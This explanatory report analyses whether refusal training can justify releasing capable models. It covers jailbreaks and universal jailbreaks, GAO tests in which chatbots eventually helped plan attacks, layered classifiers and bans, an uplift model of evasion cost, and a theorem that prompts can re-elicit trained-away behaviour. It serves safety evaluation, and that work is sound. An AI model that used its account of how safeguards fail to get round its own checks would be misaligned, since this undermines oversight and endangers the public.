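# Whether refusal training can support a safety case against AI misuse

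## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and misuse safety cases

Refusal training changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model declines harmful requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, describes the usual method. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further, either on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests or on scores that people or other AI systems give its replies. A model that learns to decline dangerous requests also declines some harmless ones, and these mistaken refusals are called false positives.

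It is disputed whether refusal training can support the argument that a dangerous model is safe to offer to the public, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. For example, a model may refuse a plainly worded request for help with a step in a dangerous procedure, then answer when the user rephrases it. Nobody altered the model between the two requests, so it was already able to answer the first one, and the training affected only whether it did.

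In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, covers two invented scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electricity grid, each tested on two of the products. Both products in the mass-casualty scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information", as quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got usable information from all four products in less than 12 hours of testing.

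GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pointed out that GAO also made no controlled comparison with an ordinary internet search. The investigators attacked whole products, including any filters and account controls around each model, so their figures don't show how refusal training performs by itself. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. No outside party verified that, and replaying old wording is a weak test because a real attacker would adapt to the new model. The GAO exercise still establishes the modest point that a first refusal is poor evidence of what a persistent user will end up with.

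### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to withhold, but developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. In the robustness tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets round refusal training, and OpenAI ran those tests without the full set of safeguards used in the live product. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak, which must get past both the model and the classifiers around it. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that someone "jailbroke" a model unless they know which safeguards were switched on.

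A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines it most strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that draws the same response as unrestricted access would. Few real techniques are likely to meet that standard completely. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats universality as a matter of degree, along two dimensions: how widely the technique transfers between questions, and how much of the model's accuracy and detail survives its use. The second dimension matters because a jailbreak that works on every topic but severely degrades the answers is of little help.

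The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is trying to put such judgements on a common scale. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber misuse, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores zero on scope if it works for only a single action or target, and three if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated categories of attack. Capability gain has the most weight, because even a very general jailbreak matters little if it gives attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere.

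Universality matters because developers expect severe misuse to require many exchanges with a model. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI similarly assumes that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. Suppose each request took two hours to unlock separately. A project that needed fifty answers would take a hundred hours, and so would the next one. A universal jailbreak that took a hundred hours to find would work for all fifty requests and any number after them, and its finder could share it with people who would never have found it themselves.

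The assumption could be wrong. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help. A single successful jailbreak would then matter much more than this reasoning implies. The company thinks sustained advice is the more likely route to harm, but says it is not confident about how likely the short route is.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

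A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In a misuse safety case, the developer argues that misuse of an AI system will not raise risk above a stated threshold. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making such a case.

In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so it does not matter who uses it. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful ones and see how far it gets. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability set in advance in the company's safety framework, above which the company must strengthen its safeguards. For instance, the threshold that concerned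 Anthropic in 2025 is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons to people with only a basic scientific or technical education. A sound inability case does not depend on refusals, because if a version of the model that answers everything cannot help an attacker much, neither can a jailbroken one.

In the other argument, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but claims that safeguards keep it from people who would misuse it. Shah and colleagues call this a "red teamed" safety case, after the red team, the people a developer employs or rewards to try to defeat its safeguards. The case depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and its evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence in an inability case. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability,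 but that more research is needed to relate this measurement to overall risk.

For some years, the case for releasing models was mainly an inability case, whether or not anyone called it that, so it could survive the failure of refusal training. Users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent the previous six months on safety measures. Clifford, who reports this, still thought the benefits of the models of that time likely outweighed their harms, largely because the models could not do very much. GPT-4 made too many factual mistakes to be a capable assistant in a cyberattack.

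### Why the safeguards argument now matters

Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, whose measures against misuse include training models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. When it tested Claude Opus 4, the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that serve as proxies for weapons work. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, with classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, offline monitoring and a bug bounty.

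A developer can thus lose the inability case without anyone having shown that the model is dangerous, because the case fails once evaluations no longer clearly show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic says that evaluations take longer to settle this as models approach the threshold. In the meantime, the developer either holds the model back or releases it relying on its safeguards.

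By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High capability in both cybersecurity and the biological and chemical domain. In biology, High means that a model could help novices make and use known threats. OpenAI still released the models to the public, arguing that a layered set of safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It described the models' own safety training as "one layer of defense" among several.

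Both companies still relied partly on inability arguments. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity, partly because Sol and Terra could not autonomously carry out attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets. Release decisions like these rely on inability arguments for the worst outcomes and on safeguard arguments for the level below.

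Other developers can expect to reach the same point. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and such frameworks call for more safeguards once a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

### The layers a request passes through

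Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) divides protective measures into those at the level of the model and those at the level of the system around it. Refusal training belongs to the model. So would removing the dangerous knowledge outright, which Shah and colleagues say would be ideal but has so far eluded researchers. Most of the other layers belong to the system. Providers combine them differently, but a request to a heavily protected model may pass through all of these:

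1. At the account check, the provider verifies who the user is, which makes it harder for someone to return after a ban and lets the provider reserve the riskiest capabilities for vetted users.
2. An input classifier, a separate AI system, reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful.
3. The model itself either answers or declines, and this is the only point at which refusal training acts.
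4. An activation classifier, a small detector, reads the model's internal state while it generates the answer and can interrupt it.
5. An output classifier reads the answer, often together with the request, and blocks it if it looks harmful.
6. In later review, slower and more accurate monitors search past conversations for jailbreaks that got through.
7. Enforcement and repair follow, as the provider suspends or bans accounts and retrains its safeguards on the attacks it has found.

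The last two stages act only after an answer has reached the user. In the GAO tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing was over, according to IBTimes UK. Late measures can still interrupt a project that needs months of help, which is another reason the safety case depends so heavily on the assumption about long projects.

All of this assumes that the weights stay on the provider's own computers. Once people can download a model, they can run it without the classifiers and account checks, and they can soon undo its refusal training too. Clifford cites a study in which researchers reversed refusal training in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. The safeguards argument, as examined here, therefore applies only to models that a company runs as a service.

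### The claim to be tested

The claim is that when a developer wants to offer a model to the public but cannot make an inability case for it, refusal training without outer layers is not adequate grounds for concluding that misuse risk stays below the threshold. This claim would be in doubt if capable red teams attacked a model that had only refusal training and needed more time to succeed than a malicious novice would plausibly spend.

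The claim that refusal training is useless is different and much stronger. It means that a developer could remove refusal training from a layered system without helping attackers. Testing this would require comparing the same system with and without refusal training, because a jailbreak of the model alone, however quick, cannot show whether refusal training adds anything to the other safeguards.

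Developers' own documents support the claim that refusal training can contribute to a safety case, but count against the claim that it is enough on its own. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many highly effective and widely known universal jailbreaks could bypass refusals in most AI models that lacked classifiers like its own. Anthropic had an interest in showing that models need the classifiers it had built, though it cites published research on attacks to support the claim. The same report lists training against harmful answers among the defences of Claude Opus 4.

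For biology, OpenAI keeps refusal training alongside its classifiers and trains the two separately so that their failures do not coincide. If refusals stopped nine in ten harmful attempts, and classifiers stopped nine in ten of the remainder, one attempt in a hundred would succeed. If every trick that got past the refusals also got past the classifiers, one in ten would succeed, and the classifiers would add nothing.

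## How a safety case turns jailbreak effort into risk

If refusals and classifiers together stop 99% of harmful attempts, the developer still does not know how much harm to expect, because a user who fails can try again. Someone who tried once a minute would probably get through within two hours. If the developer banned that user after three failures, the same 99% block rate would be a serious obstacle. To estimate risk, the developer has to work out how much time attackers would lose to the safeguards and how many would give up as a result.

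According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teamers usually stop once a model produces harmful content, and they rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools such as web search. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and their safeguards, wanted results that could help decide whether to release a model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one possible way to get such results. The case concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices make a dangerous pathogen.

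### The claims in the safety case

AISI had already published a general procedure. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting the evidence or checking it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, since people will find new jailbreaks after release.
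5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The second step covers system, access and maintenance safeguards. AISI would class refusals and classifiers as system safeguards because they act on people who already have access. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. Clymer and colleagues present their safety case as a worked example of the fifth step.

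The safety case's top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from a given class of harms above a threshold. The developer supports this with three claims. The first is that the assistant could push risk over the threshold by only one pathway, which in the example is novices making a pathogen. The second is that risk through this pathway will stay below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own policies. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place, or improve, for as long as the developer offers the assistant.

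The claim that only one pathway is dangerous is an inability argument, because it implies that the assistant lacks the capability to be dangerous in any other way. The evidence for it is experts' interpretation of dangerous capability evaluations. If those experts missed a second dangerous pathway, even perfect testing of the safeguards on the first would not reveal the mistake.

Most of the safety case supports the claim that risk through the chosen pathway stays low. The developer must show that its tests give a cautious upper estimate of risk for the coming month, that this estimate is below the threshold, and that it can correct a dangerous deployment within that month. The estimate is cautious only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers, the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the live product, and the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents.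 The assistant must also behave in the test as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition is easy to meet in their example, because they see little reason to expect an AI system to fake good behaviour in a way that would later help novices make pathogens.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

The developer first assembles a set of requests that a novice would need answered along the pathway. The set should cover each stage of the project roughly in proportion to how much help a real attacker would need with it. The staff who build the safeguards must not see the requests, since they might tune the safeguards to the test. Some requests would be too dangerous to show even to testers. The developer can replace those with milder ones, but must then show that it trained its safeguards to block the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals.

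The red team consists of contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards and members of the public who take part through a bug bounty. The developer pays contractors a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. It drops those who do much worse than their peers and gives none of them shares in the company, because shareholders gain when a model passes. Testers may word requests however they like and may start with the easiest ones. They have the resources a novice would have, including a cash budget and access to black markets for jailbreaks. They submit what they extract to a grader, which scores it against the help an unrestricted assistant would have given.

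Clymer and colleagues chose most of these rules so that testers would do better than real novices and the estimate of risk would be too high rather than too low. The rules can only partly ensure this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds all affect what it finds, and that finding nothing does not show that risk is low. A popular product also has far more users than any company has testers, so one user in a million could find by luck, and then publish, a jailbreak that fifty experts missed.

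The testers' results form an evasion cost curve, which shows the total time needed to get any number of requests past the safeguards. Its shape matters as much as its height. If testers find a universal jailbreak, the curve rises steeply before the first answer and then runs almost flat, because later answers take almost no extra time. If each request needs its own jailbreak, the curve keeps climbing. Each time the developer patches a universal jailbreak, testers must find another, so the curve rises in steps.

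Account bans add further delays, which the developer measures in a separate test and then adds to the curve. AISI says that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the method lets developers combine results from separate tests.

In deployment, the hypothetical developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is awkward to reproduce in a test. A novice working on a long project might use only a few answers in that time, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the entire list of requests. The developer therefore also patches during the test, after every third successful request. This is fair only if experts are right that a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

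### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues put the evasion cost curve into what they call an uplift model, a set of formulas that estimates how much expected harm the assistant adds. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, counted per year if the developer wants an annual figure.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- T is the time an attacker puts into an attempt. It varies between attackers, and f(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each amount of time is.
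- p_none(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds when no AI assistant is available.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same chance with the safeguarded assistant.
- r is the number of hazardous requests the attacker has had answered.
- Q is the number of such requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them.
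- E(r) is the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

In each scenario, the risk R is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, with t running from zero to infinity.

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, some of whom give up early while others keep going for months. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives expected harm. The uplift U is then the difference that the safeguarded assistant makes:

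U = R(post) − R(none).

To calculate R(none), the developer should put p_none into the integral, since the paper defines p_none for this purpose. The paper's formula for R(none) has p_pre there instead, which appears to be a slip. Using p_pre would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one, and because safeguards can only slow attackers down in this model, the uplift would never be above zero.

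One more equation connects the red team's results to the risk:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, an attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) to make the same progress. For example, if someone would have a 5% chance of success after 20 days with an unrestricted assistant, and evasion takes them 10 days, they have a 5% chance after 30 days. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by making projects longer, so that more people abandon them.

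Refusal training can therefore lower the estimate only by raising E(r). Other measures change different terms. Clymer and colleagues point out that making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, would reduce the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day, so with an unrestricted assistant the project takes 20 eight-hour days. Every attacker is willing to spend at least 10 days. The extra time they will spend beyond that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−(t − 10)/20). An attacker who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and one who gives up has none.

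With no safeguards, the project takes 20 days and about 61% of attackers keep going that long, so the chance of success per attempt is 6.07%. Without AI, the project takes 70 days, only about 5% keep going that long, and the chance is 0.50%. The rows in between show how these figures change as evading the safeguards takes more effort.

| Situation | Days needed | Chance of success per attempt | Uplift over no AI |
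|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with no safeguards | 20 | 6.07% | 5.57 points |
| Universal jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find | 20.02 | 6.06% | 5.56 points |
| Universal jailbreak that takes six hours to find | 20.75 | 5.84% | 5.34 points |
| Half an hour of evasion for every request | 32.5 | 3.25% | 2.75 points |
| Half an hour for every request, plus ten bans costing two days each | 52.5 | 1.19% | 0.70 points |
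| No AI | 70 | 0.50% | none |

Increasing the time needed to find the universal jailbreak from ten minutes to six hours, a factor of 36, removes only about 4% of the uplift. These times are realistic. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Someone who has already decided to spend a month on a project is unlikely to abandon it over one lost working day, even though an improvement of that size is a real technical achievement. In this example, a one-off delay would have to reach about 98 hours to halve the uplift.

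Half an hour of work per request adds up to 100 hours over 200 requests, so it has about the same effect on a single attacker as a one-off effort of 100 hours. The per-request work is a more lasting barrier, though, because every attacker has to repeat it, whereas a universal jailbreak takes the next attacker almost no effort once somebody publishes it.

Patching can force an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose the developer patches the six-hour jailbreak after every ten answers, and the attacker needs another six hours to find each replacement. The attacker then loses 120 hours in total, and the chance of success drops to 2.87%. If the developer had wrongly assumed that attackers could use only three answers a day, and had patched after every third answer in its tests, it would have estimated a chance of 0.49%, which is no better than working without AI and just over a sixth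 of the real figure.

Scarce expertise can also protect the system, even when a jailbreak takes only hours to find. If one attacker in ten had the skill to find the six-hour jailbreak, and the rest worked without AI from the start, the average chance of success would be 1.03%. This protection would end once someone shared the technique, because every attacker would then have close to the full 6.07% chance.

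The average evasion time can be misleading. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half are delayed by 25 days. The average delay is 12.5 days, the same as in the half-hour row, but the chance per attempt is 3.90% instead of 3.25%, because half the attackers aren't delayed at all. The developer needs the whole spread of its testers' times, which is presumably why Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable.

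The developer must also estimate how many people will attempt misuse. Suppose there are five attempts a year and the developer will accept at most one additional success every twenty years, or 0.05 a year. The six-hour jailbreak leads to about 0.27 additional successes a year and the half-hour effort to 0.14, so both exceed the limit. Adding the bans reduces the figure to 0.035, which is within the limit. With eight attempts a year, the same safeguards would no longer be enough.

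In this example the bans make the difference between failing and passing, but evaluators seldom test the part of the system that includes them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release. It also notes that companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers or on different platforms. An attacker can choose the weakest version, so the developer needs a separate evasion cost curve for each major version of the product.

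The example sets a demanding standard for refusal training. Without monitoring, an attacker who is refused loses only the time it takes to try again. A safety case could still rest on refusal training if the training forced attackers to spend long enough on every request, or if universal jailbreaks took hundreds of hours to find and nobody shared them. If a universal jailbreak of the refusals takes only hours to find, nearly all the protection has to come from other safeguards.

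### Responding after release

A risk estimate made before release can quickly go out of date, because many more people look for jailbreaks after release. The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing while the assistant is available, using red-teamers who may search for months and who also look for jailbreaks that other people have published or offered for sale. If a new estimate shows that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

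Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of one month is arbitrary, and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, attackers begin their projects at random dates and progress slowly against working safeguards. A universal jailbreak then appears, and every attacker continues their project as fast as they would with an unrestricted assistant. Over many runs with example settings, estimated risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, because attackers still have a lot of work to do once the safeguards fail. A developer that takes a month to respond would therefore have two months to spare.

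The margin depends heavily on how long the harmful project takes. In the invented example above, an attacker who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish in 20 working days, and one already halfway through could finish sooner, so a month would be too long for that pathway.

The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, which may be well before the developer hears of it. If attackers used it secretly for ten weeks, a developer that then took a full month to respond would miss the deadline. Clymer and colleagues assume that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when. This seems optimistic for a jailbreak that spreads publicly, since news of it might prompt people who would not otherwise have tried.

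Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some idea of how fast a company can respond to a jailbreak. Amazon researchers bypassed some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

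This shows that a developer can withdraw a major model and repair its safeguards within a month. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do so on its own initiative, because Anthropic was responding to a government order rather than its own estimate of risk. Anthropic also described the bypass as mild, and found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws. A universal jailbreak that exploited something more basic in the model might take much longer to fix.

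Attackers may also choose when to reveal their jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that people with strong jailbreaks might save them for more capable models. In its toy model, a jailbreak with a half-life of h months has a 2^(−w/h) chance of still working after w months. The value of a working jailbreak starts at one unit and rises by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting w months is therefore 2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/τ), and the best time to wait is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative.

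The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months. An attacker then benefits from waiting whenever a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months, and the best wait for a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is about 13 months. If attackers wait, a developer that judges its safeguards by the attacks seen so far would be overconfident, and several strong jailbreaks might appear together soon after it releases a better model.

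The method of Clymer and colleagues partly avoids this problem because the developer pays its own testers to search for jailbreaks instead of waiting for attackers to reveal themselves. The essay's argument also applies best to well-funded groups that plan ahead, whereas the safety case concerns novices. It would matter for novices too if one of those groups sold or leaked the jailbreaks it had been saving.

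### Assumptions that could fail

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it and say some are false, but a developer can make cautious choices for all of them. However, an overly cautious method that repeatedly produced findings of unacceptable risk would burden companies for no benefit and might lead people to ignore its results.

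The broadest assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This probably exaggerates the danger in some respects, because jailbroken answers may be less accurate than normal ones and some people may stop for fear that the provider will report them. It understates the danger in other respects. The formulas use the same number of attempts, a, with and without the assistant, but people may try something with AI help that they would never have tried alone. If the safeguarded assistant in the second-to-last row of the table raised the number of attempts from five a year to ten, additional successes would rise from 0.035 a year to about 0.095, which is over the limit of 0.05.

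Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unrestricted assistant. A sensible attacker would use jailbreaks only for questions that are hard to answer any other way. Suppose only 40 of the 200 answers were that hard to get, and the attacker could find the other 160 elsewhere without losing time. At half an hour per request, jailbreaking would then take 20 hours instead of 100, and the chance of success would be 5.35% instead of 3.25%. A developer could allow for this by testing only the requests that matter most, if its experts knew which those were.

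Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. Links between attempts do not change the expected number of successes if the developer has the average chance of success right. But a published jailbreak makes many attempts easier in the same few weeks, so successes would tend to cluster, and an annual average could hide a short period of much greater danger.

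The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. In the uplift model, this is a rise in p_none, which reduces uplift even though attackers are no less likely to succeed.

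That is reasonable when the baseline consists of textbooks and search engines. It is less reasonable if developers include each other's products in the baseline. Suppose one company's assistant already gave attackers the 5.84% chance from the example. A second company could release an equally weak assistant and correctly report no uplift, and the first could then say the same about its own. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the baseline as a world in which no AI assistant is deployed, but a company that wanted a lower figure might choose a different baseline.

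The method is also harder to apply when there are many ways to cause the same kind of harm, as in cybersecurity, because no list of requests will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. They reason that if attackers cannot get the model to help with that task, they probably cannot get it to help with anything worse. The developer would still need evidence or expert judgement to support that inference.

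Harms that require little help from the assistant are the hardest case. Suppose an attack needed only five answers and one day of work, and each answer still took an extra half hour to get. The safeguards would add two and a half hours to the project. Every attacker in the example has at least ten days to spare, so nobody would give up, whereas the same delay per answer removed about half of the uplift from the longer project. Bans would also help little, because with one ban for every twenty answers, most attackers would finish before their first ban.

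A one-month response would also come too late for an attack like this. Clymer and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and leave faster threats as an open problem. A developer facing an attacker who needs only a few answers would need safeguards that almost nobody could get past even once, or good evidence that the answers would be of little use.

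## Why refusal training leaves the behaviour reachable

More than a few people could probably get past refusal training at least once. The training makes harmful answers less probable but leaves the model with the knowledge it needs to write them.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks a token, usually with some randomness. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. Refusal training then makes a refusal the most probable reply to a harmful request.

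### How developers train refusals

Training a model on example refusals makes each token of those refusals more probable. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so other replies become less probable. The training does not test whether the model can still write them.

Training on scores is called reinforcement learning. It makes the model's own high-scoring replies more probable. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which protects the model's other abilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among current methods, along with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate scoring system.

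The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a reply y to a request x is:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × e^(s(y)/λ) / Z

Here s(y) is the reply's score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A low score multiplies a reply's probability by a small number, but never by zero. Suppose the original model helps with a harmful request 70% of the time and otherwise refuses, refusals score ten points more, and λ is 1. The probability of a harmful reply then falls from 70% to about 1 in 9,400. Someone who made the request a hundred times would almost certainly see only refusals, even though the training had removed none of the model's knowledge. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula is only a guide.

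Training on pairs of replies gives even less assurance about the harmful reply. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that such methods specify only how probable the preferred reply should be relative to the rejected one, so both probabilities can rise or fall together. If training raised the probability of a particular refusal from 1% to 10% and that of a particular harmful reply from 1% to 2%, it would have widened the gap as intended but also doubled the probability of the harmful reply.

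### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

If training lowers the probability of a behaviour without reaching zero, a suitable prompt might raise it again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that such a prompt must exist under certain conditions. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

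P₊ is the well-behaved component, P₋ is the ill-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. This is like having one of two authors write the whole text. The ill-behaved author writes it with probability α, and a reader can tell which author it is only from the text.

The theorem has two further conditions. Wolf and colleagues score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The first condition is that the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The second is that P₋ is distinguishable from P₊. When P₋ writes a text, both components assign a probability to each next sentence, and the logarithm of P₋'s probability divided by P₊'s must average more than a fixed number β, however long the text already is.

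Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. The prompt needs this many sentences, using natural logarithms:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works by updating odds. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the ill-behaved component is writing:

odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If a prompt s of n sentences is sampled from P₋, each sentence adds more than β on average to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s), so the total averages more than nβ. At least one prompt must therefore have a total above nβ, which multiplies the odds by more than e^(nβ). Wolf and colleagues show that the whole model's score differs from P₋'s by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s), which is two divided by the odds. Once the prompt is long enough to bring P₊(s)/P₋(s) below αε/4, the difference is smaller than ε. Solving for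 n gives the bound.

For example, suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million and β is 2, so that each sentence of the prompt multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The prompt then needs about 7 sentences to bring the odds to even (log(1,000,000)/2 ≈ 6.9). If the developer trains the model until the weight is one in a billion, the prompt needs about 11.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component, starting at one in a million | Weight, starting at one in a billion |
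|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 78% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 96% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about three and a half sentences to the prompt needed to produce it, because that length depends on the logarithm of α. The failure rate also rises abruptly with prompt length. A developer that tested the first model with four-sentence prompts would see bad behaviour about three times in a thousand, but eight-sentence prompts would produce it most of the time. A low failure rate on short prompts is therefore weak evidence about longer ones.

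Stronger training might even shorten the prompt needed. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for a version of Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning as for the version that had only been pretrained. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If training reduced α from one in a million to one in a billion but also raised β from 2 to 4, reaching even odds would take 6 sentences instead of 7.

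With some simple defences, a user needs a longer prompt, but the theorem still guarantees that a long enough one will work. If the provider generates k replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length grows by (log k)/β, which is 2.3 sentences for a hundred replies when β is 2. Safety instructions at the start of every conversation do more, because the prompt must grow roughly in proportion to their length. The model's refusals also become part of the conversation and shift the odds back towards the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text overall.

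### What the theorem leaves open

The mixture itself is a weak assumption. Wolf and colleagues note that one can divide a model's training text by source, treat each source as a component, and group the components into better and worse ones. The other conditions are stronger, since the worse group must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. A model that became more likely to refuse as a manipulative prompt got longer might contain no such component.

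Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins in their experiments. They trained a copy of Llama 2 to show the bad side of a personality trait, such as being disagreeable, and measured how quickly the ordinary version came to behave like the copy. Their estimates of α ranged from roughly one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, yet a few sentences were enough to change the ordinary model's behaviour. For one trait, the change came after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. These results are reasonable support for the mechanism, but being disagreeable takes no specialist knowledge.

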